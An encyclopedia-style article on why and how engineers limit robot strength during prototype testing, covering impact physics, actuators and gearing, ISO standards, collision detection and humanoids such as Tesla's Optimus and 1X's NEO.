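# Limits on robot strength during prototype testing

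## What robot strength is and how it injures people

Engineers limit a newly built robot's strength during prototype testing so that it doesn't push harder, move faster or release more energy than nearby people and equipment can withstand. Some limits are physical, such as a small motor, a fence or a tether (the rope or strap from which a test crew hangs a robot), and others are software settings. Nearly all of them depend on an estimate of what the robot can do. A crew picks a tether for the pull it expects, a brake for the expected turning force, and a clear zone for the distance in which the robot should stop.

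If builders underestimate a robot's strength, these protections can fail together. Suppose they expect the robot to move at 2 metres per second and it reaches 3. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so with the same braking force the robot needs 2.25 times the distance to stop. It also jerks the tether harder and hits the fence harder. *Safety of machinery* (2010), the general standard for machine design from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), uses the term "common cause failures" for failures of separate items that result from a single event. A wrong estimate of strength has much the same effect, and a second barrier adds little protection if its designer used the same estimate.

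The excess strength may be deliberate. *AthenaZero* (Morgan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed research robot whose larger motors have a peak rating of 130 amperes, but whose drivers (the electronics that feed the motors) pass no more than 70. Torque rises with current, so drivers that passed more current would make the same robot stronger. The excess may also be unexpected, because someone misjudged the parts or how they work together.

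*'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears* (Ngo, 2025) describes a July 2025 video of a failed restraint. A Unitree H1, a full-size humanoid from a Chinese maker, thrashes as it hangs from a crane until the whole apparatus crashes to the ground and narrowly misses the technicians. No independent party had verified the clip when Ngo wrote, and it does not show whether the robot was stronger than the crew had assumed or the crane was too light for a moving load.

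### Several quantities under one name

"Strength" covers at least six physical quantities. Force is a push or a pull, measured in newtons. Holding up a one-kilogram bag of sugar takes about 10 newtons. Torque is turning force, the product of a force and its distance from the pivot, so a hand that presses with 100 newtons on the end of a 30-centimetre spanner applies 30 newton metres. Speed is measured in metres per second, and a brisk walk is about 1.5. Power, in watts, is force multiplied by speed. Running up a flight of stairs takes more power than walking up, though both lift the body to the same height.

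Kinetic energy is the energy of motion, equal to half the mass times the square of the speed. It is why a light hammer can drive a nail that no one could push in by hand. Effective mass is the mass a person would feel if a given point of the robot struck them in a given direction. A door, for example, feels much heavier near the hinges than at the handle. For a single hinge, the effective mass is I/r², where I is the door's inertia (its resistance to being turned) and r is the distance from the hinge, so halving the distance makes the door feel four times as heavy. A robot arm has several hinges, and its effective mass changes with its pose.

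Two robot arms of equal power can be dangerous in different ways. An arm that pushes with 1,000 newtons at 0.1 metres per second delivers 100 watts, as does one that pushes with 50 newtons at 2 metres per second. A person can step back from the slow arm, but it will crush a hand against a table. The fast arm presses on the same hand with about the weight of a five-kilogram bag. It is dangerous because of its impact, which depends on how much mass is moving.

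### Actuators, gears and heat

An actuator moves a joint. It is usually an electric motor and sometimes a hydraulic cylinder. Electric motors of a practical size spin fast but produce little torque, so designers put gears between the motor and the joint. A gear ratio of N to 1 multiplies the torque by N and divides the speed by N. It also multiplies the effective inertia of the rotor, the motor's spinning part, by N² at the joint. At 100 to 1, the rotor resists a push on the arm 10,000 times as much as it would without gears.

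Morgan and colleagues let a one-kilogram pendulum strike the wrist of their own arm, which is geared at 5 to 1 at the shoulder, and then the wrist of a Franka FR3, a commercial arm geared at 80 to 1 or more. Their arm had an effective mass of 0.83 kilograms and a peak impact force of 124 newtons, compared with 3.3 kilograms and 208 newtons for the Franka. The Franka is also heavier, but the team calculated that the rotors more than double the effective mass of arms geared this way. Their own arm can still move fast, and it threw a tennis ball at 30.8 metres per second.

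*RAIPAL* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) says that conventional methods push humanoid arms toward either "strong and slow" or "fast and weak" designs. The arm it describes, from the Korean institute KAIST, combines two kinds of actuator.

| Actuator | Gear ratio | Peak torque | Sustained torque | Top speed without load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper arm | 22:1 | 180 N·m for 26 seconds | 56 N·m for 30 minutes | about 2 turns per second |
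| Forearm | 7.33:1 | 12.6 N·m for 15 seconds | 3.9 N·m for 45 minutes | about 14 turns per second |

The resulting arm weighs 8.9 kilograms, can lift 20 kilograms and, in another test, moved its end at 20.6 metres per second. It avoids the old choice between strength and speed, so a crew that assumed it was weak because it was fast would badly underestimate it.

The two torque columns show peak torque, which an actuator can deliver briefly, and continuous torque, which it can sustain. They differ because current heats the motor's windings, and the heating grows roughly with the square of the torque. For short overloads, Kim and colleagues use the rule that torque squared multiplied by time stays constant, so a motor at half its peak torque lasts about four times as long before it overheats. The gap between peak and continuous torque is large. The KAIST arm handled 20 kilograms for a minute,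 but its demonstration of continuous work used 5 kilograms for 25 minutes.

The peak figure matters more for safety, because 26 seconds is long enough to injure someone. A cut-out that trips at a set temperature, such as AthenaZero's software safeguard at 80 °C, protects the motor but trips too late to protect a person. Makers also mean different things by "peak". *Human-Level Actuation for Humanoids* (2025), a proposal for standard measurements, uses the word only for bursts shorter than half a second, whereas the KAIST figure holds for 26 seconds. Two actuators with the same listed peak torque may therefore differ considerably in strength, and a data sheet that gives only the continuous torque can understate the torque available in the first seconds by a factor of three.

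### Kinds of contact

How a given strength injures someone depends largely on whether the person can move away. *Requirements for Safe Robots* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, 2009), a study from the German Aerospace Center, sorts contacts on this basis, and then by whether they are fast or slow, blunt or sharp. In a free impact the struck body part can recoil, while in clamping the robot traps it against something that does not give way, such as a wall, a table, or another part of the robot.

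A simple model shows why this matters so much. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, set it out step by step. The robot is a mass m_R moving at speed v, the body part is a mass m_H at rest, and the flesh between them is a spring of stiffness k. The spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed. By then the pair has lost kinetic energy equal to ½μv², where

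μ = m_R·m_H / (m_R + m_H),

and the spring has stored it. A spring under a force F stores F²/2k, so the peak force is

F = v·√(kμ).

In a free impact, μ can never exceed m_H, however heavy the robot. For a 4-kilogram head, raising the robot's effective mass from 4 to 40 kilograms increases the peak force by only about 35 per cent, whereas doubling the speed doubles the force. A clamped head cannot recoil, so m_H is in effect infinite and μ equals m_R. The same tenfold increase in mass then more than triples the force. The model leaves out any push from the motors during the blow and treats flesh as a perfect spring, so its numbers are rough, but crash tests show the same levelling-off in free impacts, and engineers use the equation to calculate speed limits from pain thresholds.

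Once a body part is trapped, the motors keep pressing. The force is roughly the joint's torque divided by the distance from the joint to the point of contact. An actuator that delivers 180 newton metres presses with 360 newtons at half a metre and 1,800 newtons at ten centimetres. An arm close to full stretch can press even harder, just as a person can shift a heavy wardrobe by bracing a nearly straight leg against it. Haddadin and colleagues calculated that the available force grows without limit as an ideally rigid arm nears full stretch, and that even their 14-kilogram lightweight robot could break facial bones in this pose if nothing detected the contact.

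Clamping is also common in the injury records. The same study cites raw data from the United Auto Workers, the American car workers' union, in which most robot injuries involved a trapped body part. OSHA's *Robotics*, a page from the US workplace-safety regulator, lists a 1984 case in which a maintenance worker entered a robot's working range and the robot pinned him against a steel safety pole.

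Injury from sharp contact depends on pressure, which is force divided by area. A push of 100 newtons is uncomfortable through a fingertip-sized pad of one square centimetre. The same push through a point of one square millimetre produces a hundred times the pressure. Changing the gripper or tool can therefore make a tolerable force cause a wound, even if the robot is no stronger.

Even a weak robot can injure someone by falling on them, because gravity supplies the energy. If a 50-kilogram machine topples and its centre of mass drops by half a metre, it releases about 245 joules. By comparison, the KAIST arm lost about 32 joules of kinetic energy in each blow when it hammered nails. Any contact may also knock a person over, and they may then be injured when they hit the floor or a table edge. Haddadin and colleagues left such secondary impacts to later research.

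### Prototypes and the people who test them

Builders make a prototype to find out how a design behaves before they settle on the version that others will use. Its parts, wiring and software may change from one week to the next. The engineers and technicians around it have to come close to attach sensors, free a snagged cable, hold the tether, or stand ready to catch the robot.

Accident studies of industrial robots suggest that testing robots is hazardous. An OSHA guideline cites research from Sweden and Japan in which many accidents happened during programming, adjustment, testing and repair, when someone was within the robot's reach and the power was available. The guideline refers readers to a 1986 standard, so its evidence concerns the factory arms of that period, and "many" is not a rate per hour of exposure. OSHA's technical manual adds that robots move slowly while an operator teaches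 them a task. That gave those workers an advantage over a crew measuring how fast a humanoid can turn or kick, which has to let the robot move fast.

In a recent incident described in heise online's *Malfunction*, a Unitree H1 lashed out while hanging from a frame in a Chinese factory. A test engineer nearby had to flee, and colleagues switched the robot off before it hurt anyone. According to the article, robots are often suspended this way during movement tests so that they don't tip over and damage themselves. The H1 can produce 360 newton metres of torque at a joint, according to New Atlas. In December 2025, a smaller Unitree model, the G1, kicked an engineer and caused him pain while it was copying a person's movements, according to a machine-written summary, OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025). Both models are on sale, so their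 testers know them better than they would know a true prototype.

Testers stand closer to the robot than later users will, and they know less about it. ISO says that the ideal use of its method requires knowing how people use the machine, its accident history and the health records. A prototype has no accident history, and the tests are partly meant to find out how people will use it.

### The order of safety measures

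General machinery safety has a settled ranking of protective measures. ISO assumes that a hazard "will sooner or later lead to harm" if nobody takes protective measures. Designers should begin with inherently safe design, which removes a hazard or reduces its risk through the machine's construction or operation, without guards or protective devices. They then address the remaining risks with safeguarding, which means physical barriers and protective functions such as a sensor that stops the machine when someone comes near. Information for use (warnings, signs, instructions) comes last.

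ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2003), an earlier edition, explains the order by saying that built-in measures are likely to stay effective, whereas even good safeguards may fail or people may defeat them, and people may not follow instructions. The 2010 edition is still current, but the ranking should outlast it. The standard's catalogue entry lists a second draft of a new edition, on which voting has closed.

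The ranking can be applied to strength limits in different ways. A motor that cannot produce more than 20 newton metres is a clear case of inherently safe design. A motor that can produce 180 but is held to 20 by a separate device looks more like safeguarding, because ISO counts a "limiting device", which keeps a machine within a designed limit, as a protective device. But the standard also has a clause on applying inherently safe design to control systems, so the distinction is not clear-cut. Designers who follow the standard also consider the machine's ability to do its job, which ranks second only to safety. A robot too weak for its task fails on that criterion, and builders may learn little from a prototype too weak to resemble the final product.

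Four positions on early testing follow from this. Some engineers would build the prototype too weak to cause serious harm, so that safety doesn't depend on software or a fence. Others would give it the full strength of the intended product and rely on the controller to limit the force it uses. A more traditional approach is to allow a strong machine but keep people out of its reach whenever it has power. The fourth is to start with low limits on strength and autonomy and raise them in steps, each only after tests at the previous level justify it.

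## The case for robots too weak to cause serious harm

A limit built into the hardware still holds when the software, sensors or operators fail. Zinn, Khatib and colleagues made this argument at Stanford in the early 2000s, in *Towards A Human-Centered Intrinsically-Safe Robotic Manipulator*. They accepted that monitoring software can interrupt some faults before an arm hits anyone, but argued that even the most robust system can behave unpredictably after an electrical, sensor or software fault. In their view, an arm's mechanics therefore determine how safe it can become.

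The case for weak robots is stronger because collisions are so short. When Haddadin and colleagues drove their lightweight arm into the head of a crash-test dummy at 2 metres per second, the main peak of the blow lasted only 6 to 10 milliseconds. In that time a controller would have to detect the contact, send a command and reverse a moving motor. Zinn and colleagues describe the same difficulty with torque control, in which sensors measure the torque at each joint and the motors yield to it. An arm controlled this way feels light when someone pushes it slowly, but a hard blow is over before the control loop can respond, so the person feels the arm's real inertia.

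Hardware limits are especially useful for prototypes, because the control software may be only days old and nobody has run it long enough to find its faults. A motor's limits stay the same until someone changes the motor, its gears or its power supply. Crews do change these parts during development, and they then have to work out the limit again.

### Small motors and low gearing

Ohm's law limits the current a small electric motor can draw, and therefore its torque. Suppose a motor with a winding resistance of 2 ohms runs from a 24-volt battery. When it stalls against an obstacle, it can draw at most 12 amperes. If it produces 0.05 newton metres per ampere, its maximum torque is 0.6 newton metres. A 10-to-1 gearbox raises that to 6 newton metres, or 20 newtons of force at the end of a 30-centimetre arm. No programming error can make the arm push harder. AthenaZero's current limit is easier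 to undo, because a crew would only need to change the drivers.

A small motor limits force much better than it limits speed. As a motor spins, it generates a voltage that opposes the battery, and the motor stops accelerating when the two voltages are equal. The motor in this example reaches that point at 480 radians per second, so with no friction or load the end of the arm would move at about 14 metres per second. With gears of 40 to 1, the arm would push with 80 newtons and reach only 3.6 metres per second, but the rotor's effective inertia at the joint would be 16 times as large. With either set of gears, the motor's greatest power is 72 watts, so in one second it can put as much as 72 joules into a moving arm.

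Low gearing also lets a person push the joint backwards, which engineers call back-drivability. Gears multiply the motor's friction as well as its torque. If the motor has 0.02 newton metres of friction, someone pushing on the end of the 30-centimetre arm needs about 0.7 newtons to overcome it with 10 to 1 gearing, and about 7 newtons with 100 to 1 gearing. Some gears lock when anyone tries to turn them from the outside. A person trapped under a back-drivable arm can lift it off after the power fails.

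An arm that a trapped person can push away also goes limp without power and drops its load. Designers often add a brake to prevent this, but a closed brake stops the person from pushing the arm away. Low gearing also means the arm needs a larger motor to lift the same load, and that motor draws current and heats up for as long as it holds the load.

### Light links and tendons

Effective mass depends on where the weight is. If an arm swings from the shoulder and is 60 centimetres long to the hand, a one-kilogram motor at the elbow, halfway along, adds a quarter of a kilogram to the effective mass at the hand. The same motor five centimetres from the hand adds more than 0.8 kilograms. Designers therefore use light links and put the motors in the body, with cords or cables to pull the joints as tendons move fingers.

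A motor in the robot's body doesn't add its weight to the moving arm, but its rotor's inertia still resists the arm's motion through the gears. Tendons therefore reduce impacts most when the gear ratio is also low. Tendons also stretch, which makes the arm harder to control. Zinn and colleagues judged that earlier lightweight arms had limited success for this reason. The arms' motors were far from the joints, and the flexible drive trains connecting them limited how quickly the controller could correct an error, so performance was "modest at best".

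### Springs between the motor and the arm

A spring between the gears and the link partly isolates the rotor from a collision. When the arm hits something, the link stops and the rotor keeps turning for a moment, winding up the spring. Suppose the spring has a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, measured at the hand, and a hand moving at 1 metre per second stops instantly. During a ten-millisecond collision, the rotor's side travels at most one centimetre further, so the spring adds no more than 10 newtons to the force of the impact. With a rigid connection, all of the rotor's momentum would go into the collision.

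Springs in a robot arm's joints protect people only in the first moments of contact. If the arm traps a hand against a table, the spring winds up and the hand soon takes the motor's full force. Springs also make an arm wobble and respond late, and they store energy that can move the arm after the motor stops. Their benefit in blows to the head is disputed, because Haddadin and colleagues found that softening joints that were already moderately flexible helped little.

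Variable-stiffness joints are meant to recover some of the lost precision. The joint is stiff while the arm starts and stops, when wobbling matters most, and soft during the fast middle of the movement. One design copies the biceps and triceps, with two motors that pull the joint in opposite directions through springs. If both motors pull harder, the joint stays where it is but becomes stiffer. This requires springs that stiffen as they stretch, such as conical ones, because an ordinary spring's stiffness stays the same. Variable-stiffness joints also usually need two motors each.

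A variable-stiffness joint, however, lacks part of the advantage of a hardware limit, because it depends on a command to soften. If that command never arrives, the arm makes its fast movement with a stiff joint. A cautious crew would have to assume the stiffest setting, since the hardware alone can't ensure a softer one.

### Stanford's paired motors

Zinn and colleagues wanted a low effective mass without losing performance. They observed that a joint needs most of its torque for slow work, such as holding up the arm and its load or following a planned path. The quick changes in torque, which mainly correct disturbances, are much smaller. One motor normally does both jobs, so it has to be powerful, and it usually needs high gearing, which increases the arm's effective mass in a collision.

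The Stanford design gives each joint two motors. A large one in the base supplies slow torque through a spring and a cable, and a small one at the joint makes quick corrections through a stiff transmission with a low gear ratio. The controller divides the required torque between them. Because the large motor carries the weight, the small one has almost nothing to hold up and doesn't need large gears. In a collision, the spring keeps the large motor's rotor from adding to the initial impact, which comes only from the light arm and the small rotor.

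The group built an arm with two such joints, and the effective inertia at the joint fell by almost a factor of ten. The arm could follow position commands that varied up to about twice a second with the large motors alone, and about five times a second with both sets. The tracking error at the shoulder fell from about 0.04 radians to 0.004. Injury estimates from this line of research contained a unit error, which Haddadin and colleagues later corrected, but the inertia figures don't depend on it. The design mainly protects against impacts, and the large motor can still crush a trapped hand once the spring has wound up.

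A later Stanford team replaced the large motors with pneumatic muscles, which are rubber tubes in braided sleeves that shorten when air fills them. In *Design and Control of a Bio-Inspired Human-Friendly Robot*, Shin, Sardellitti and colleagues calculated the effective mass of four arms with the shoulder and elbow at the same angles. They also divided each arm's effective mass by the load it can carry, because small motors and low gear ratios can make an arm light simply by making it less capable.

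| Arm | Greatest effective mass in this pose | Effective mass per newton of payload |
|---|---|---|
| PUMA 560, a conventional robot arm | 24.88 kg | 1.15 kg |
| Stanford arm with paired motors | 3.51 kg | 0.058 kg |
| Stanford arm with pneumatic muscles | 0.98 kg | 0.032 kg |
| Average American man's arm | 2.11 kg | about 0.034 kg |

The last figure in the table follows from the team's assumption that a man can work repeatedly with a load of 62 newtons. The pneumatic arm is 3.6 times better than the arm with paired motors by effective mass alone, but only 1.8 times better per newton of payload, so about half of that advantage comes from its smaller payload. Both Stanford arms still do far better than the PUMA. These results come from simulations of one pose, and the physical test rig had a single joint.

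Even a mechanical design that doesn't depend on software can have mechanical faults that the crew must guard against. If a pneumatic muscle bursts, for example, the opposing muscle can jerk the joint, so Shin and colleagues planned to add a brake at each joint and a skin to contain the rupture.

### Limits in the standards

The 2006 edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, set numerical limits for robots working near people. According to Haddadin and colleagues, a robot could work beside people if its tool or mounting flange moved at no more than 0.25 metres per second, its dynamic power stayed within 80 watts, or its static force stayed within 150 newtons. They found these limits needlessly restrictive, because their own arm had caused no serious injury by the crash-test measures in free impacts at 2 metres per second.

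The limits were also lenient in that a robot had to meet only one condition, so an arm moving at 0.25 metres per second qualified even if it could press on a trapped hand with 1,800 newtons.

ISO 10218-1:2025 has a separate class for weak robots, called Class I. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) explains that a Class I robot has to meet three limits: its moving parts weigh no more than 10 kilograms, its tool can't move faster than 0.25 metres per second, and it can't press with more than 50 newtons. The force limit draws on a University of Mainz study of when pressure begins to hurt, and 50 newtons is below that point for every body part studied.

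These limits apply to the machine's maximum capability without its safety functions, so a strong arm with a software speed limit doesn't qualify. At the limits, a 10-kilogram arm whose whole mass moves at the same speed would have about 0.3 joules of kinetic energy and deliver 12.5 watts of power. The KAIST arm is light enough to pass, but its top speed is about 80 times the limit.

In return, the makers of Class I robots may use simpler safety electronics. The standards grade the reliability of a safety function from a, the lowest level, to e. Class I robots need only level b, which a single unmonitored circuit can reach, while stronger robots generally need level d. Ferraro and colleagues warn that a company that later fits a Class I arm with a dangerous tool may need level c or higher, and that a stopping function that relies on both a level-b robot and a level-c gripper may reach only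 level b.

Few humanoids could qualify for Class I. A mobile robot's weight includes its moving base, so Ferraro and colleagues expect most mobile robots to fall into Class II. The standard also covers only industrial robots. It excludes consumer products and service robots that work where the public has access, so it doesn't cover household humanoids.

### Tesla's and 1X's robots

Elon Musk promised a weak humanoid when he announced the Tesla Bot, now called Optimus, in August 2021. The Drive quotes him as saying that, on a mechanical and physical level, "you can run away from it and most likely overpower it". He said it would move at five miles an hour and that anyone who could run faster would be fine. The Independent's *Elon Musk unveils Tesla robot that’s ‘intended to be friendly’* reports the same promise. According to Fortune (2021), the robot would carry 45 pounds (20 kilograms) and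 lift 150 pounds (68 kilograms).

The lifting figure seems inconsistent with a robot that anyone could overpower. Lifting 68 kilograms takes an upward force of about 670 newtons, more than four times the static force in the 2006 standard. A person might be able to push over a 57-kilogram robot but not open its arms.

The current specifications of Tesla's Optimus robot are uncertain. *Robot, Tesla svela a Shanghai il nuovo Optimus che parla e lavora* (MeteoWeb, 2026), an Italian article from March, reports that Tesla officially presented the third-generation Optimus, and gives its weight as 57 kilograms and its top speed as 12 kilometres an hour. *Tesla случайно показала робота Optimus Gen 3 до официального анонса* (Jin, 2026), a Russian news item published six months later, reports that images hidden in Tesla's Android app had revealed the design before its official presentation. The accounts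 conflict over when Tesla officially presented the robot, so the March figures need Tesla's confirmation.

If the reported figures are right, Optimus weighs what Musk said it would but moves about 50% faster. Many fit adults can run at 12 kilometres an hour for a few minutes, but young children and frail people can't. The article doesn't give joint torque or grip force, so outsiders can't use it to check whether a person could overpower the robot. Customers won't be able to test this soon either, because Tesla has delayed deliveries. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* that Musk blamed the delay on the hands, durability and AI.

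The household robot NEO, from 1X, uses many of the mechanical ideas described above. According to 1X's *NEO*, it weighs 66 pounds (30 kilograms) and has tendon drives with little inertia, a soft polymer body and joints that can't pinch. 1X advertises it as gentle and safe, which is a looser promise than Musk's. IoT World Today's *Humanoid Robot Designed to Automate Home Chores* gives lower strength and speed figures from an earlier announcement, so the published design has become stronger and faster. The last column below is calculated from each robot's weight and top speed.

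| Robot | Weight | Lifts | Carries | Top speed | Kinetic energy at top speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Bot, as announced in 2021 | 57 kg | 68 kg | 20 kg | 2.2 m/s | about 140 J |
| Optimus, unconfirmed figures from March 2026 | 57 kg | not given | not given | 3.3 m/s | about 320 J |
| NEO, earlier figures | 30 kg | 70 kg | 20 kg | 3.4 m/s | about 170 J |
| NEO, 1X's later figures | 30 kg | 70 kg | 25 kg | 6.2 m/s | about 580 J |

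NEO weighs about half as much as the robot Musk announced, but at full speed it would carry about four times the energy. At 6.2 metres per second it would cover 100 metres in 16 seconds, faster than many adults can run. Its hands can move at 8 metres per second. If a hand had an effective mass of one kilogram, which is only a guess, it would then carry 32 joules, about as much energy as the KAIST arm lost in each hammer blow.

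*1X NEO机器人手部大升级* (钟 2026), a Chinese report on NEO's new hand, gives the bending force of a fingertip as 45 newtons, a little under the Class I limit. But an arm has to exert about 80 newtons to lift its listed 18 pounds (8 kilograms). 1X also lists a score below 250 on the Head Injury Criterion, a car-industry measure based on how sharply a blow accelerates the head. Without the speed of the blow and the part of the robot that struck, little can be inferred from the score about a hand moving at 8 metres per second. NEO is light and soft for a humanoid, but by these specifications it is not too weak to injure someone.

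### What weakness costs, and which tasks can bear it

The first drawback of limiting an arm's force is that the arm can lift less. Suppose its motors can push up or down at the robot's hand with a force F, and the arm's own weight exerts a downward force W there. When the arm lifts, the motors also have to raise the arm itself, so the load can weigh at most F − W. When it presses down on a person's trapped hand, its weight adds to the push, and the force is F + W. If the downward force is limited to 50 newtons and W is 10, then F can be at most 40 and the arm can lift 30 newtons, or about three kilograms. If W is 20, the arm can lift only about one kilogram. A lighter arm can therefore lift more under the same limit.

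A robot moving at 0.25 metres per second takes four seconds to move a cup one metre, and a task with hundreds of such movements may take so long that nobody wants the robot to do it.

A robot on legs needs enough strength to hold itself up and keep its balance. If a 57-kilogram robot stands on one bent leg, with the knee 15 centimetres from the vertical line through its centre of mass, the knee has to supply roughly 84 newton metres. A 30-kilogram robot needs about 44. A knee limited to 20 newton metres would give way under either robot. A robot that stumbles also has to move its leg quickly to catch itself. Builders can reduce the strength a walking robot needs by making it lighter, but they can't eliminate the need.

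Many of the first tasks for robots need little strength and no legs. In July 2026 the Indian newspaper Mint carried a Wall Street Journal report in which Brad Porter, the founder and chief executive of Cobot, described his company's wheeled robots. They have arms for pushing carts in hospitals or sorting parts in factories, move at walking speed, and lack a crushing grip. "We don't need to impart a lot of energy into this space," he said. Another maker, Dexmate, puts the battery and electronics in a wheeled base. The low centre of mass helps keep the robot upright, so it doesn't need strong legs for balance.

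Pushing a cart takes little force. If rolling resistance is two per cent of the weight, a loaded cart of 150 kilograms needs a push of about 30 newtons to keep it moving. But at a walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, the cart carries nearly 150 joules, more than the Tesla Bot of 2021 would have carried at full speed. A weak robot can build up that energy over several metres and may then be unable to stop the cart quickly. Crews testing such a robot therefore have to limit the loads it pushes as well as its strength.

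If a robot will sort parts or fetch light objects, a weak prototype can do the same work as the product and give its builders realistic results. They learn less from a weak prototype if the product has to carry 25 kilograms or recover from a stumble. They can still use it to check wiring, sensors and simple movements, but they won't see the most forceful movements until they switch on a stronger machine.

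## The case for strong hardware held back by its controller

A prototype with the finished product's motors has the product's weight, friction and heating from the first day, even if software holds the motors to a fraction of their strength. The crew can raise that limit later just by changing a setting. If the crew starts with small motors, it has to replace them later with larger ones, which make the arm heavier, so the joints above them need more torque and the engineers have to tune the controller again.

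Derating means running hardware below the force, speed or power it is capable of. People who favour this approach accept that the machine could seriously hurt someone, and they rely on the controller to prevent it.

### Why engineers build in spare strength

A walking robot needs far more strength to catch itself than to walk. Suppose a leg has an inertia of 1.5 kilogram square metres about the hip and must swing forward 0.8 radians, or about 46 degrees. If the hip accelerates the leg for the first half of the swing and brakes it for the second, a half-second swing takes about 19 newton metres of torque, ignoring gravity. After a stumble the robot may have only a quarter of a second, and the same swing then takes about 77 newton metres. Halving the time quadruples the torque and multiplies the peak power by eight. The robot may use that reserve for only a few seconds a day, but it needs it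 to avoid falling.

A company may also install a larger motor from the start because it expects customers to want the robot to lift heavier loads. Holding 5 kilograms at a distance of 60 centimetres takes about 29 newton metres of torque at the shoulder, and holding 25 kilograms takes about 147, in addition to the torque needed to hold up the arm itself. Upgrading the shoulder later would also mean new gears, bearings and wiring.

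Strong motors also run cooler. At half its sustained torque, the KAIST arm's larger actuator would produce a quarter of the heat. Designers who want a robot to work all day therefore choose motors by their continuous torque and get higher peak torque as a by-product. Much of a robot's spare strength may exist only because its builders wanted to avoid overheating.

Builders of general-purpose robots also don't know which jobs the robot will do. Its shoulder has to be strong enough for the heaviest crate it might lift, even if it mostly moves cups. Using one design for every job saves the cost of separate parts and lets engineers reuse the control software.

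These reasons apply more clearly to a product than to its first prototype. The crew can leave heavy loads and long shifts for later, but a robot can stumble in its first walking test. The legs are therefore the hardest part to derate. A tight limit on them protects people from kicks but makes falls more likely.

### Caps on torque, speed and energy

The same robot arm can be mild or dangerous depending on its settings. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues, 2022) lists two of the four safety presets of the UR10e, a 33.5-kilogram arm from Universal Robots that can carry 12.5 kilograms.

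| Limit | Second-strictest preset | Least strict preset |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 200 W | 1,000 W |
| Momentum | 10 kg·m/s | 100 kg·m/s |
| Speed of tool or elbow | 0.75 m/s | 5 m/s |
| Force at tool or elbow | 120 N | 250 N |
| Stopping time | 0.3 s | 1 s |
| Stopping distance | 0.3 m | 2 m |

The presets limit several quantities because no single cap is enough. A torque cap doesn't limit speed. If the motors may add only 5 newton metres to the torque that holds the arm up, and the arm has an inertia of 0.5 kilogram square metres, half a second of that added torque brings the robot's hand, 60 centimetres from the shoulder, to 3 metres per second. A speed cap doesn't limit the force on a person's trapped hand, and neither cap accounts for the load. A 12.5-kilogram load moving at 0.75 metres per second has a momentum of 9.4 kilogram metres per second, which is almost all that the stricter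 preset allows for the arm and load together, so the loaded arm would have to move more slowly.

Torque caps usually work by limiting the current in the motor drivers, and they have to allow for the arm's weight. An arm that needs 30 newton metres to hold itself horizontal can't work with a cap of 20. With a cap of 40, its weight and motor together can press down with 70 newton metres, which is 140 newtons on a hand trapped half a metre from the joint. A better controller calculates the holding torque for each pose and caps only how far the motor's torque can differ from it. This makes the cap depend on an accurate model of the arm and its load.

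A controller can also give the robot an energy budget, which engineers call an energy tank. At each step the software multiplies every joint's torque by its speed to find the power, subtracts the energy used from the budget, and weakens the motor commands when the budget runs out. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi, 2023) takes the budget's size from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for industrial robots that share space with people. The specification lists how much force each part of the body can take before contact hurts. If flesh behaves like a spring, these limits correspond to about 0.5 joules for a brief blow to the hand and 1.6 joules for one to the chest. A one-kilogram bag of sugar dropped from five centimetres lands with about 0.5 joules.

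Lifting 5 kilograms by one metre takes 49 joules, so a budget this small has to exclude work done against gravity, and with it the energy the load would release if dropped. Zanella and colleagues point out that a tank holding far more energy than the task needs has no effect until it is nearly empty. They also note that a robot can release a permitted amount of energy dangerously fast, so some controllers limit power as well.

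### Detecting a collision

Caps apply whether or not the robot is touching anyone, while collision detection lets the controller respond once contact begins. In *Collision Detection and Reaction*, Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues (2008) describe how it works on their 14-kilogram lightweight arm. A model predicts the torque each joint needs for the planned movement, based on the arm's masses, their acceleration and gravity. Sensors measure the actual torque at each joint. If the two differ by more than a set threshold, the controller assumes something has hit the arm.

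The team set the threshold at 10 per cent of each joint's maximum torque, and later versions reduced it to 3 to 5 per cent. A lower threshold catches lighter contacts but causes more false alarms, because the model is never exact and the sensors are noisy. Filtering out slow changes helped, since a hard blow changes the torque faster than most model errors. But the filtered check can miss a slow squeeze, so the controller must also run the unfiltered check.

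A threshold set as a percentage rises with the strength of the actuator. For a joint that can produce 180 newton metres, a 10 per cent threshold is 18 newton metres, so the arm could press with 180 newtons at ten centimetres from the joint before the controller detected the contact. With the Unitree H1's 360-newton-metre joint, it could press with 360 newtons. Builders who add spare strength therefore need better sensors and a better model to detect the same contact. They also need to enter the load correctly, because a tool that weighs two kilograms more than the model assumes adds about 16 newton metres when held 80 centimetres from the joint, nearly enough to trigger a false alarm at the 18-newton-metre threshold.

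After detecting a collision, the arm can stop, retreat or go limp, which means it still carries its own weight but yields when someone pushes it. Haddadin and colleagues compared these reactions by driving the arm at 0.4 metres per second into a sprung sled that imitated a human arm. None of them reduced the first peak of force, which passed in less than 25 milliseconds. When the arm stopped or retreated, it moved only 10 to 12 millimetres further. The limp arm moved further but stopped pressing within 0.4 seconds. The team recommended retreating first and then going limp.

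They also tested the robot arm on a person who stood relaxed and couldn't see it coming. When it struck the person's chest at 0.7 metres per second, the controller detected the contact in about 14 milliseconds and kept the force below about 75 newtons, compared with over 150 newtons when the controller didn't react. When it struck the person's outstretched arm at 1.5 metres per second, the reaction didn't soften the first impact but removed the pressure that followed. These results are encouraging for a light arm with a torque sensor in every joint. A prototype without such sensors has to estimate the torque from motor current, and friction in the gears makes that estimate less precise.

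The way a robot stops also matters, and machinery standards distinguish several stop categories. In category 0, the robot loses power immediately and the joints brake as fast as they can, so the arm may leave its planned path. In category 1, the motors brake the arm before the power goes off. In category 2, the motors brake the arm and the power stays on while a safety system checks that the arm doesn't move. Svarny and colleagues measured 2,250 collisions with three robot arms and found that the stop category had an important effect on the results. A crew that has tested one kind of stop therefore can't assume that another will be as gentle. On a legged robot, a category 0 stop may also cause a fall.

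### How fast the arm may move

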